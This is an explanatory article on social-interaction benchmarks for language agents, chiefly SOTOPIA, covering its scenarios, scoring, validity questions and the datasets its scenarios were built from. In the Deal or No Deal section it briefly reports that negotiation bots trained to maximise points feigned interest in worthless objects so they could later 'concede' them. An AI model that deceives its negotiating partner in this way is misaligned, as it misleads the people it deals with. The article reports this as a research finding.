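# Social-interaction benchmarks for language agents built from existing datasets, and the validity of their scenarios

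## What a social scenario contains and what makes it valid

A social-interaction benchmark tests how well a language agent deals with others in conversation. A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses what to say and do. The tester describes a social situation, gives the agent a character and a private goal, lets it talk to a partner, and scores the result. Many of the situations come from older datasets collected for other purposes, such as multiple-choice questions about everyday behaviour or conversations about the price of second-hand goods. How well a score measures social skill depends partly on where the situations came from.

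The best-documented case is SOTOPIA, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2024) introduces it with an example in which two friends, William and Mia, are camping in the wilderness on a cold night with one blanket. William's goal is to keep the blanket, and Mia's goal is to convince him to share it. Mia asks for the blanket, and William answers that he is cold too and needs it more. She suggests sharing it to keep them both warm, but he is not comfortable lying that close. Mia gives up, puts on more clothes and moves away, and the episode ends. According to the evaluation printed beside the example, Mia missed her goal and the friendship seems to be worse for it.

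### The parts of a scenario

A scenario consists of a shared context, private social goals and any limit on who may take part. A family dinner, for instance, needs two members of one family. Mia and William both know about the cold night, the single blanket and their friendship. Neither knows the other's goal, so Mia has to find out from William's replies how firmly he means to keep the blanket.

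Characters are separate from the scenario, and each has a profile with a name, age, occupation, personality traits, values and a secret. The relationship between two characters determines how much of each one's profile the other sees. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything but the secret; acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and some public information; strangers see nothing. A scenario with a particular pair of characters is a task, and one conversation played out on a task is an episode. The partner, who plays the other character, can be a model or a person. A judge model then reads the finished episode and scores both participants.

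No answer key could list the right moves in a social scenario in advance, because they can depend on who the characters are and, just as much, on what the partner does. One of SOTOPIA's tasks is to get a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an appeal to social norms may work well with a partner who values conformity, while a caring partner may respond better to hurt feelings. In a negotiation, someone selling a car for at least $3,400 should probably push for more after a high first offer, but defend the price or threaten to walk away after a low one.

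### Static and interactive tests

Older tests of social understanding do have an answer key. Gong, Chen and colleagues describe the usual format in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026). The model reads a story and a question, then picks the answer it finds most probable from a set of options. One option is correct, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. In a static version of the blanket story, the question might be how Mia will feel when William refuses, with three answers to choose from.

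*SI-Bench* (2025) adopts the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1920 definition of social intelligence as the ability to understand others and to act wisely in human relations. Static tests mostly measure understanding. This limitation matters because people usually act on what they understand about a partner, but models do not always do so.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found a very simple case in which a language model predicted its opponent well but played badly. Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win counted +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet scored an average of 0.971 points per round below the best possible play. Random moves would have scored 1.0 below, and the winning replies to the model's own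 predictions only 0.048 below. The models date from 2023, and the best of them, Mixtral, had a smaller shortfall of 0.542, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. But the result does show that a model can predict an opponent's moves without using those predictions to choose its own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) now treats this "knowing-doing gap" as a standing criticism of static tests.

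More recent evidence supports this, with some qualifications. Gong and colleagues applied four techniques that raise scores on static tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the models in conversations with users, most of them simulated. None of the techniques brought a statistically significant improvement on mathematics, physics, coding or document editing. In emotional-support conversations, GPT-4o improved, while fine-tuning lowered Llama's ratings for safety and ethics. However, theory of mind arguably shouldn't be expected to help much with physics, and, unlike William, none of the conversation partners had a rival goal.

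Saturation was another reason to move away from static social benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues noted that models had begun to exhaust some of them, and *SocialVeil* (2026), a benchmark that builds on SOTOPIA, describes many as nearly saturated on certain subtasks.

SOTOPIA's first results, now dated, seemed to support the change to interactive tests, though they were not a clean comparison of the two formats. Llama-2-70b-chat had matched or beaten OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on several static tests of language understanding. In SOTOPIA it scored lower on all seven dimensions, with an average goal score of 5.38 out of 10 against 6.45. Zhou and colleagues read the episodes and found that Llama often dropped its character, failed to move the conversation forward or did not respond to what its partner had said. They guessed that it had received less training on human feedback and user conversations. But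 the static tests measured general language understanding, so they differed from SOTOPIA in subject as well as in whether the model had a partner who responded.

Interaction also makes scores harder to interpret. In one SOTOPIA episode, the two characters had to find a friend they had in common, and GPT-4 failed and scored low largely because its partner, Llama, kept ignoring its questions. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *NICE* that a failure in open-ended conversation cannot be traced to any one ability, because such conversation calls on many at once. Their benchmark instead uses 137 static items written by hand. Each tests a single narrow skill by having the model rank three possible responses from best to worst. Five frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ranked all three correctly on 75.1% of items on average, compared with 70.4% for 14 educated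 Chinese adults. The models were consistently weak at communication, including communication over several turns. The static format can therefore still locate a weakness, but it does not test whether a model can produce its own responses while someone argues back.

### SOTOPIA's size and protocol

SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios from items in six older datasets, and the authors checked them. For each scenario, SOTOPIA samples five pairs of characters that meet the scenario's constraints, which makes 450 tasks. It then runs every pairing of four models on each task.

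The participants take turns. On each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture such as a smile or a hug, take a physical action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave. All of this happens in text. *From Vision to Interaction* (2026) observes that most interactive tests of social skill still work through language. An episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. The limit was set at 20 because people could normally finish most tasks within it.

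GPT-4 then scores each participant on goal completion, believability and knowledge gained (0 to 10 each), effect on the relationship and financial or material benefit (−5 to 5 each), and keeping secrets and respecting social rules (−10 to 0 each). For the goal score, the instructions in the appendix to the *SOTOPIA* preprint (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) require the judge to restate the participant's goal, analyse how far the participant achieved it, and give a whole number. The other six dimensions are included because people rarely want only one thing. A goal score alone would count William keeping the blanket as a full success, even though he may lose some of Mia's goodwill.

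SOTOPIA also groups the 20 tasks that looked hardest for GPT-4 into a subset called SOTOPIA-hard. It measures difficulty by the gap between a high estimate of what any model could score on a task (the average plus three standard deviations) and a low estimate of GPT-4's score (its average minus three standard deviations).

Later papers often report an overall score, the plain average of the seven dimensions. The original scales give this average a possible range of −30/7 to 40/7, but *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) lists financial benefit on a scale of 0 to 10, which changes the range to −25/7 to 45/7. If the judges in two papers actually used different scales, their overall scores are not comparable.

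These details matter because other research relies heavily on SOTOPIA. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls it the most authoritative benchmark in its field and names three earlier methods that had been validated only on SOTOPIA and its hard subset. Any bias in the 90 scenarios therefore affects the evidence for those methods too.

### What it means for a score to be valid

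In the measurement literature on AI, validity now mostly means how well evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. This usage comes from psychology and education, and it differs from the common habit of calling a test itself valid or invalid. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is decent evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because reasoning covers much that olympiad problems leave out. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

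Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Validation consists of stating and checking A. They apply this to ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. When researchers collected new photographs by the same method, models scored about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores therefore supported conclusions about which model is better, but not about how often models label images correctly.

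Someone might claim, based on SOTOPIA goal scores, that agent X is better than agent Y at handling social conflict. This claim assumes that the results would hold on new tasks of the same kind. Statistical guarantees of this normally require independent samples, but SOTOPIA's 450 tasks are not independent because they come in groups of five that share one situation and one pair of goals. The relevant number for the variety of situations is therefore 90. The claim also depends on four other questions that need separate answers.

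A valid set of scenarios should cover the situations of interest. Someone chose a few dozen scenarios about friends, flatmates and sales to represent social conflict in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items entirely from readily available datasets, while another 27.0% did so in part. Having many items does not help if they all come from the same narrow range of situations.

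The validity of a scenario depends partly on whether the situation, and the behaviour in it, resemble real interaction. In the blanket episode, a model that gives up the blanket doesn't get cold, so it may be more generous than a shivering camper. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark can also be realistic but narrow. *SI-Bench* draws on 2,221 real dialogues, but all of them come from a single social networking application.

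**Does the score record success?** Mia's goal score is low because William kept the blanket. But William had said he was uncomfortable, and many people would think it right to stop asking then. A judge that follows the instructions will still mark Mia down. Whether judges agree with people is a separate question. Scoring methods in general also give some reason for concern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design or score format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. All 56 benchmarks used single-turn tasks, so the finding suggests a possible problem with conversational tests but isn't direct evidence of one.

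An agent could succeed through prior exposure if its model's training data included the source dataset or the scenarios themselves. On a static test, the model may have memorized the answers. The effect is subtler in a conversation, because the partner's replies vary, but a model trained on hundreds of similar negotiations may be able to predict what the other side wants.

### Why authors reuse datasets

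Writing scenarios by hand is slow. *SocialEval* (2025) has 153 scenarios, written as branching scripts. Each took about 12 hours and $40, and building and checking the whole set took about four months. An existing dataset offers thousands of situations for almost no extra time or money. People wrote or prompted many of them, which slightly reduces the risk of getting the same few plots that models tend to generate. Some also convert easily into scenarios. A sale listing, for example, already has an item, a description and an asking price, and needs only a buyer and a seller with their own targets. These advantages may help explain why 42.6% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks.

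They advise against reusing existing data where there is a choice, because it gives benchmark designers less control over what their test measures. In their example, students sit a mathematics exam without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from those questions has the same easy numbers and cannot show how a model handles large ones, even though its designers never decided to leave large numbers out.

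Social datasets can leave out situations that are hard to score or collect. A multiple-choice question needs a situation with one answer that most people agree on, so whoever collects such questions has reason to throw out ambiguous cases. Those may be the cases that would give two people the most to talk about. Researchers who study bargaining want a clear price and a clear end to the deal, so they have little use for a sale that falls through because the buyer took offence. Writing scenarios from scratch does not remove the problem. *SocialEval* has fewer scenarios in which one character harms another because it had too few public scripts to draw on for them.

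## Source corpora of social norms and everyday commonsense

Three of the six datasets behind SOTOPIA's scenarios contain general knowledge about social life. Social IQa is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Social Chemistry 101 pairs situations with the norms people apply to them, and NormBank records how people expect others to behave in different places. Their makers wanted to test or teach models, so they had no reason to write situations two people could act out. Zhou and colleagues put randomly sampled items into GPT-4's prompt to "inspire" new scenarios, so GPT-4 had to supply whatever an item lacked.

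### Social IQa

*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) was the first large-scale benchmark for commonsense reasoning about social situations. Each of its 37,588 questions has a short context and three possible answers. In one, Alex has spilled freshly prepared food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. The options are "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess".

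*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. The researchers extracted about 24,000 common event phrases from stories, blogs, books and a list of idioms, then replaced people with variables and uncommon details with blanks, as in "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". Crowd workers answered up to nine kinds of question about each event, such as what PersonX intended, what PersonX had to do first and how others would feel. This gave 877,108 statements about what probably comes before or after an event. Other workers judged 86.2% of a random subset to be valid.

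Social IQa took its events and question types from ATOMIC. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, first turned each event phrase into a sentence. In the next task, workers expanded the sentence into a fuller context, adapted the question, and wrote two right and two wrong answers. The researchers collected more wrong answers by showing workers the same context with a different question. In one example, the original question was what Alex will want to do next. Workers who were instead asked what Alex needed to do beforehand wrote "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat", which are sensible answers to that question but wrong for the original one. Because workers wrote these as correct answers, a model can't easily pick them out by their style.

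At least three workers then answered each finished question, and the researchers discarded any question on which no answer got a majority. They did not report which country the workers lived in.

The spilled-food item provides almost no material for a conversation. Only Alex is present, nobody objects to mopping up, and nothing is at stake. A scenario writer would have to invent, for example, a flatmate who cleaned the floor that morning and wants Alex to scrub it before leaving for work. Other items do have two people, but often one is simply helping the other, as when Kai fetches Carson's tools because Carson can't reach them. Six of the nine question types are about the main character and three are about other participants, according to *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, a 2022 paper on social intelligence in language models. Only one of those three asks what the others will want.

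Some answers marked correct are not the ones raters find most plausible. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) sampled 125 questions from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a more general test. Five people rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated two answers to the same question. In 22.4% of the questions from each test, the marked answer did not have the highest average rating. For example, one question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing well. The raters found "proud" the most plausible answer, with an average of 4.8, but it was not the marked answer.

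The 22.4% probably overstates how many answers are wrong. Across the Social IQa sample, marked answers averaged 3.86 and top-rated answers 3.98. If the whole difference comes from the mismatched questions, where raters scored another answer above the marked one, the marked answer trailed by only about half a point in those questions. With five raters, that gap could easily be chance. When people saw all the answers together, their majority choice matched the marked answer over 87% of the time. But when Palta and colleagues inspected the mismatched questions by hand, they found many more ambiguities and other faults than in an equal number of other questions. On the mismatched Social IQa questions, the average accuracy of nine language models fell from 84.1% to 53.8%, and people's fell from 94.4% to 71.2%. All the raters lived in the United States and had a degree, so the study could not detect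 answers that seem wrong elsewhere.

Another known problem is annotation artefacts, which are patterns in the wording of answers that reveal which one is correct. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large, a 2018 language model, on Social IQa. When they hid the context and question, it still chose correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 66.0% with the full text. But *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2021 study of several commonsense tests, found that a model without such training scored close to chance on Social IQa when given only the answers. The same model beat chance by more than 32 percentage points on HellaSwag and more than 23 on PIQA. The artefacts in Social IQa therefore seem to be weak, and a model may have to learn them from the training questions.

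### Social Chemistry 101

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) built *Social Chemistry 101* to record the unspoken norms that people use to judge everyday conduct. They gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations and asked workers to write one to five "rules of thumb" for each. A rule of thumb is a judgment of an action, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Workers wrote as if explaining acceptable behaviour to a five-year-old, and each rule had to make sense without the situation that inspired it. Workers produced 292,000 rules and labelled them with attributes such as how many people they thought would agree and how much cultural pressure they felt about the action.

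The situations came from four places:

| Origin | Situations | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a forum on Reddit | 32,000 | 31% | "I'm scared of being a dad" |
| r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong | 30,000 | 29% | "banning my ex from my Spotify account" |
| ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories | 30,000 | 29% | "They had so many questions that I couldn't answer." |
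| Dear Abby, an advice column | 12,000 | 12% | "Family of Six Tries Not to Be a Burden on Weekend Hosts" |

The forum and advice-column entries are only titles. The title about the Spotify account leaves out who pays for it, how the couple broke up and what the ex wants now. But it involves two people who probably disagree, so it is a better start for a scenario than the example about Alex's kitchen floor. The story sentences are weaker material because, although Forbes and colleagues chose ones that were likely to mention two characters, those characters may have no disagreement.

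The rules of thumb can supply some of the missing conflict. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", they include rules against injuring people and against stealing, and a rule that wanting revenge is OK. The puncher and the thief can therefore accuse each other of wrongdoing, but the rules don't specify what either of them wants from a conversation. The puncher might want the money back, an apology or an end to the friendship, and each goal would make a different scenario.

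The 137 annotators were 89% white and 55% women, and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues limit the corpus to the judgments of English-speaking cultures in North America. The public release omits the annotators' demographics, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, a 2025 study that used 400 of the rules, had to request their gender, age and income from the corpus's creators.

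Two studies have tested how far these judgments hold elsewhere. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked 612 volunteers from many countries to judge 300 examples from the corpus, then correlated each group's average ratings with the original labels. The correlation was 0.76 for volunteers from English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those from a group of African and Islamic countries, and 0.45 for those from Latin America.

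Some of this gap may come from sample size, because averages from fewer people are noisier and noise lowers a correlation. The English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 judgments and Latin America only 281. But sample size can't explain all of it, since the Baltic countries reached a correlation of 0.73 with 140 judgments. Santy and colleagues also chose examples partly because they were controversial, so agreement on ordinary items is probably higher.

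CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023), in *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, compared the rules with norms from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. A program matched situations from the corpus with similar Zhihu questions. GPT-3 then extracted norms from the most popular answer to each question, and three people with long experience of both cultures corrected the results. Among 3,069 pairs of norms, 35% agreed, 14% contradicted each other and 51% were unrelated, either because the situations didn't really match or because the Chinese answer contained no relevant norm. Contradictions make up 29% of the related pairs. In one contradictory pair, about telling a teacher that a classmate cheated, the American rule is that it's bad to be a tattle-tale, while the Chinese norm is that there is nothing wrong with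 reporting the cheat.

Some of these contradictions may reflect differences in class rather than culture. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that over 80% of Zhihu's users are middle class, compared with 47% of the workers who wrote the American rules.

### NormBank

Whether dancing is fine depends on who is dancing and where. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore collects 155,423 norms, each of which gives a setting, a behaviour, a label for the behaviour (expected, okay or unexpected) and the conditions under which the label holds. The conditions can concern a person's role, attributes such as age or religion, what else the person is doing, and the environment, including the time, weather and country. The scheme draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre performance.

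One entry states that it is okay to smoke a cigar in a limousine if the smoker is an adult, the other person is older than a young schoolchild and not bothered by smoke, and the limousine's rules allow smoking. Changing one condition can reverse a label. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work.

The settings came from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and MovieGraphs, a dataset of social situations in film clips. GPT-3 listed roles and behaviours for each setting in response to prompts such as "Some roles at a casino:". English-speaking workers in the United States then received a setting and a behaviour and described conditions that would make the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. This reverses the order in Social Chemistry, where workers started from a situation and wrote the norm.

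NormBank supplies a place and roles, which the other two corpora often leave out. The cigar entry also includes another passenger's feelings. A scenario could start from a conflict between the smoker and a passenger who hates smoke, but the entry describes a case in which they have no dispute, and it gives neither person a reason to care about this particular cigar. Many entries require only one person, such as one in which a technician hangs film to dry in a darkroom.

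In quality checks, outside evaluators judged 82.5% of the sampled situations sensible, meaning that all the conditions could be true together, but only 55% fully correct. Some of the disagreement may come from the evaluators' ignorance. Ziems and colleagues give the example of honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year, which one annotator marked as normal and another, who didn't know the custom, marked as unexpected. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the 17.5% of situations not judged sensible, because seeing that two conditions clash usually takes little cultural knowledge.

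### What remains without the answers

A scenario writer can reuse the situation from an item and discard the answers, which removes many of these defects. Nobody in a conversation about Alex's floor has to choose from three options, so it doesn't matter whether the marked option was the most plausible or whether its wording gave it away. Several of the faults that Palta and colleagues describe lie entirely in the question or its answers. In one item, Riley is looking at Jesse's new haircut, and the question is what will happen to Jesse. None of the answers could happen to him, but a scenario can still use the haircut.

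Ambiguity remains, though it does less harm. In another item, Robin changes Aubrey into clean clothes, and the options for describing Robin include "a kind caretaker" and "a reliable friend". The right answer depends on their relationship, which the context doesn't specify. A SOTOPIA scenario limits which relationships the characters may have, so whoever writes one from this item must decide which to allow. If GPT-4 writes it, the scenario will reflect GPT-4's assumptions about who usually looks after whom.

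Filtering for agreement also removed some contexts from Social IQa. The researchers dropped questions on which workers couldn't agree, and each question's context was lost unless another question used it. Those contexts are still missing when the answers are later discarded. In NormBank, discarding the answers removes any wrong "expected" or "okay" labels, but contradictory conditions are part of the situation and remain until someone repairs them.

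Narrow cultural range is the hardest defect to remove. "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", an example from the instructions to the Social Chemistry workers, is a dilemma only where people might expect a tip. Deleting the rule about tipping doesn't remove that assumption from the situation. The comparison with Zhihu measured disagreement between norms, so it can't show how common such situations are. Only 3,069 of the 104,000 situations passed its test for a close match, but the rest may well have Chinese counterparts, because the similarity threshold was strict and the site's search was poor.

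The norms can also affect scores through SOTOPIA's judge, GPT-4, which marks participants down for breaking social rules. Santy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same 300 examples, and its judgments correlated at 0.74 with those of people from English-speaking countries but at only 0.47 with those of people from Latin America and from the African and Islamic countries. A scenario without any written norm may therefore still be scored by mostly American standards.

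### What each origin selects for

Each origin also favours some situations over others. Nobody seems to have compared these corpora with a representative sample of people's daily interactions, so most of the following is inferred from how the material was produced.

r/AmItheAsshole contains only disputes that somebody thought worth posting. The poster is probably unsure who was right or wants support from strangers. Disagreements that two people settled in a minute are unlikely to appear, and so are conflicts that someone is too frightened or ashamed to describe. Only one party to the dispute writes the title. Many titles also describe what the narrator has already done, but a scenario needs something the characters can still affect.

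People who post on r/confessions tend to write about things they have kept to themselves. One person pretends to hate pickles so that a partner who loves them can have them all. This would make a good secret for a character, but the pretence would end if the couple talked about it. Forbes and colleagues used keywords to filter out hateful or disturbing posts from the forum, which may have removed some serious conflicts too. For Dear Abby, an editor also chooses which letters will interest readers.

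Social IQa's events came from text, not from crowd workers' imaginations, and a detail stayed in an event phrase only if it appeared with its verb often enough. In Alex's case, the floor stayed, while whatever PersonX spilled became a blank. Text is also subject to reporting bias, because people seldom write down what seems too ordinary to mention. To avoid this bias, ATOMIC collected causes and effects from workers instead of extracting them from text, but its events remained exposed to it. What workers found easy to imagine probably had more influence at the next step, when they filled in the contexts. These average about 14 words, which is enough to describe a lost arm-wrestling match or a hotel check-in but hardly enough for a ten-year quarrel between sisters.

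The corpora also share source material. ROCStories supplied events for ATOMIC, from which Social IQa was built, and 29% of the situations in Social Chemistry, so a benchmark that samples from both Social IQa and Social Chemistry gets less variety than it would from two independent corpora.

NormBank's film scenes probably favour places where something dramatic can happen, and GPT-3's lists probably favour typical behaviour. Ziems and colleagues tried to offset this by also prompting GPT-3 for unexpected behaviours. The gaps in the lists can be partly measured, because workers could type in their own condition when the menu didn't have the one they wanted. GPT-3 was much better at listing who might be in a place than what they might do there: workers typed in 9% of conditions about roles but 59% of conditions about what else a person was doing.

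## Source datasets of negotiation, persuasion and shared search

SOTOPIA's other three sources are records of games that pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played for pay. The pairs divide a pile of objects in Deal or No Deal, haggle over a second-hand item in CraigslistBargain, and look for a friend they have in common in MutualFriends. Each game gives two people something to settle, which an item about spilled food or a cigar usually doesn't. SOTOPIA took no scenarios from two similar datasets, CaSiNo and Persuasion for Good, but these include information missing from the other three, such as whether the players liked each other and whether they did what they had promised.

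### Deal or No Deal

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) showed two workers the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and asked them to agree by chat on who would get what. Each worker privately saw how many points each object was worth to them, so neither knew at the start what the other wanted. The values were random within three limits: the objects totaled 10 points for each worker, every object was worth something to at least one of them, and some objects were worth something to both. The workers therefore couldn't both score 10.

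When one player marks the deal as done, both separately enter the split they think they agreed on. Each player then scores the value of the objects they get, or zero if the two entries conflict. After 10 turns, the players may give up, and both score zero.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports games that people played against bots. In one, the pile had two books, one hat and two balls.

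| Player | Each book | The hat | Each ball | Whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Person | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

In one chat, the bot asked for the books and the hat. The person offered it one book and one ball, keeping the hat and the other book and ball, and the bot accepted. The bot scored 4 and the person scored 5, with 3 for the book, 2 for the ball and 0 for the hat. The bot's ball was worth nothing to it, so swapping that ball for the person's hat would have given the bot 6 points and the person 7.

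After that swap, the deal would be Pareto optimal, meaning neither player could gain without the other losing. The hat and the balls would be with the only player who values them, and the bot would lose 4 points, or the person 3, by giving up a book.

A Pareto-optimal deal can still be lopsided. With the same pile and values, a more stubborn bot held out for both books and the hat, and the person settled for the two balls. The bot scored 10 and the person 4. This deal is also Pareto optimal, because the person could gain only by taking a book from the bot, and its total of 14 points is higher than the 13 from the more equal split.

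Pairs of human players reached agreement in 80.1% of conversations, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto optimal. In the rest, at least one player could have done better without the other doing worse.

A game's scoring rule also determines which deals count as good. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on SOTOPIA-hard and on a similar division game with peppers, cherries and strawberries. In the division game, whoever got more points won. Both players are better off at 7 to 6 than at 5 to 4, but under that rule both results count as the same win for the person over the bot, so a model that aims only to win has no reason to look for the swap.

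The game gives players little to talk about. Messages average 7.6 words, and most are bare offers such as "i want the ball and 2 books". Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, attribute this to the lack of any context that would give players a reason to want the objects. The game still allows some strategy. Bots that Lewis and colleagues trained to maximise their points sometimes pretended to want a worthless object so that they could later "concede" it.

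### CraigslistBargain

He and colleagues wanted conversations closer to everyday haggling, so they collected 1,402 real advertisements from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, a classified-ads website. The posts came from the six most popular categories: housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Both players see the description, the listed price and any photos. The buyer also gets a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price, so each post makes three scenarios. The seller's target is the listed price. Either player can submit a price for the other to accept or reject, and either can quit.

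The buyer's target price is always below the seller's, so no price meets both targets. But either side can accept a price worse than its target, and in a later test pairs of people agreed on a price 91% of the time.

To train and test bots, He and colleagues scored each deal by its distance from the midpoint between the two players' targets. For a listed price L and a buyer's target B, the midpoint is M = (L + B)/2, and a buyer who pays p scores (M − p)/(M − B). The seller's score is the negative of the buyer's. In one conversation, a television was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $192, so the midpoint was $233.50. The players settled on $225, so the buyer scored 8.5/41.5, or about 0.20, and the seller −0.20.

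That score omits part of the deal. The seller also agreed to deliver the television for free, which would take a real seller time and petrol. He et al. encouraged side offers like this, and they make the conversations richer, with messages about twice as long as in Deal or No Deal. Chawla et al. object that side offers also make it hard to tell how well anyone negotiated. Someone would have to put a price on the delivery before deciding who did better.

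The targets are also cruder than the advertisements. The same three percentages apply to every item, regardless of condition or demand. A buyer might hope to get an old phone for half the listed price, but is unlikely to expect that for a flat in San Francisco. Although the items are real, the buyers have no real reason for wanting a particular price, and workers often supplied one themselves. One buyer wrote that their mother was very sick and that they had to take leave from work to look after her.

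### CaSiNo

Chawla and colleagues tried to combine the simple scoring of Deal or No Deal with conversations as rich as those about sale listings. Two players act as campsite neighbours and divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player gets a random ranking of the three goods, and a package is worth 5 points if its kind ranks first, 4 if second and 3 if third. Before talking, they watch a short tutorial on negotiation and think of reasons for their priorities, such as needing extra water for a hike. If either player walks away, both get 5 points.

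In a sample conversation, one player ranks water first, then food, then firewood, while the other ranks food first, then firewood, then water. The first player mentions early on that their group doesn't care much for fires, and later gives up all the firewood for all the water and one package of food. They score 19 and 22, a total of 41 out of a possible 42. If both had had the same priorities, the total would have been 36 however they divided the packages, so one player could have gained points only at the other's expense.

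Afterwards, players rated their satisfaction and how much they liked their opponent. Their points correlated only modestly with satisfaction (r = 0.38) and with liking (r = 0.28). Some players scored few points but were satisfied because they thought their opponent's reasons were good. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a negotiation might still count as successful, so they recommend considering points, satisfaction and liking together. It would count as a failure on points alone, much as Mia would get a lower SOTOPIA goal score for accepting that William needs the blanket.

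### MutualFriends

*Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which the two players' interests don't conflict. Each player has a private list of 5 to 12 invented friends, with three or four details about each, such as school, employer or hobby. Exactly one friend is on both lists. The players chat for up to five minutes and succeed if both select that friend. To discourage guessing, the interface allows only one selection every 10 seconds.

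The skill is choosing which detail to mention first. If nearly all of one player's friends prefer mornings, saying so may rule out many candidates on the other player's list. People tended to start with details that had few different values. They succeeded in 81% of games, and most failures happened because someone left early.

Success in this game is weak evidence of how pleasant or attentive a partner is. He and colleagues built a rule-based bot that gave out a lot of information with little selection. It found the friend in 88% of games with people, compared with 89% for pairs of people. But its partners rated its cooperation at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for human partners, and complained most often that it wasn't listening or didn't understand.

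Researchers can run the original game on current models without turning it into a story. *BEDA* (2025), a paper on estimating what a partner believes, has language models play both sides of it for up to 20 turns. SOTOPIA instead puts the search in a social setting, as in the episode where GPT-4 failed because Llama did not answer its questions.

### Persuasion for Good

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired workers at random and asked one to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The persuader received tips on persuasion strategies, while the other worker knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least 10 turns, each privately entered a donation of anywhere from nothing to their full payment for the task. 54% of the workers being persuaded and 42% of the persuaders donated.

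Researchers can compare what people said with what they privately donated. In 300 annotated conversations, 236 people agreed to donate. Of these, 88 gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised. The 88 are 37% of those who agreed, although the paper reports 43%. A judge who read only the conversations would have counted all 236 as successes for the persuader.

Zhou and colleagues cite Persuasion for Good as an inspiration for the attributes of SOTOPIA's characters, but do not list it as a source of scenarios. For Persuasion for Good, Wang and colleagues gave workers questionnaires on personality, moral values, personal values and decision-making style, and SOTOPIA's characters have attributes of all four kinds. Zhou and colleagues write that these characteristics all affect behaviour in strategic conversations, which overstates the evidence. Only 4 of the 23 traits measured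 were statistically significantly associated with donating: agreeableness, care for others, benevolence and a rational style of decision-making. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first two associations, but the other two are less certain because the researchers tested so many traits.

At least one interactive evaluation uses the persuasion data directly. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) tests persuading agents on 300 samples from the dataset. A language model with an assigned persona plays the person being persuaded. On each of up to 10 turns, GPT-4o-mini judges ten times whether that person intends to donate, and the agent succeeds if most of that turn's judgments are yes.

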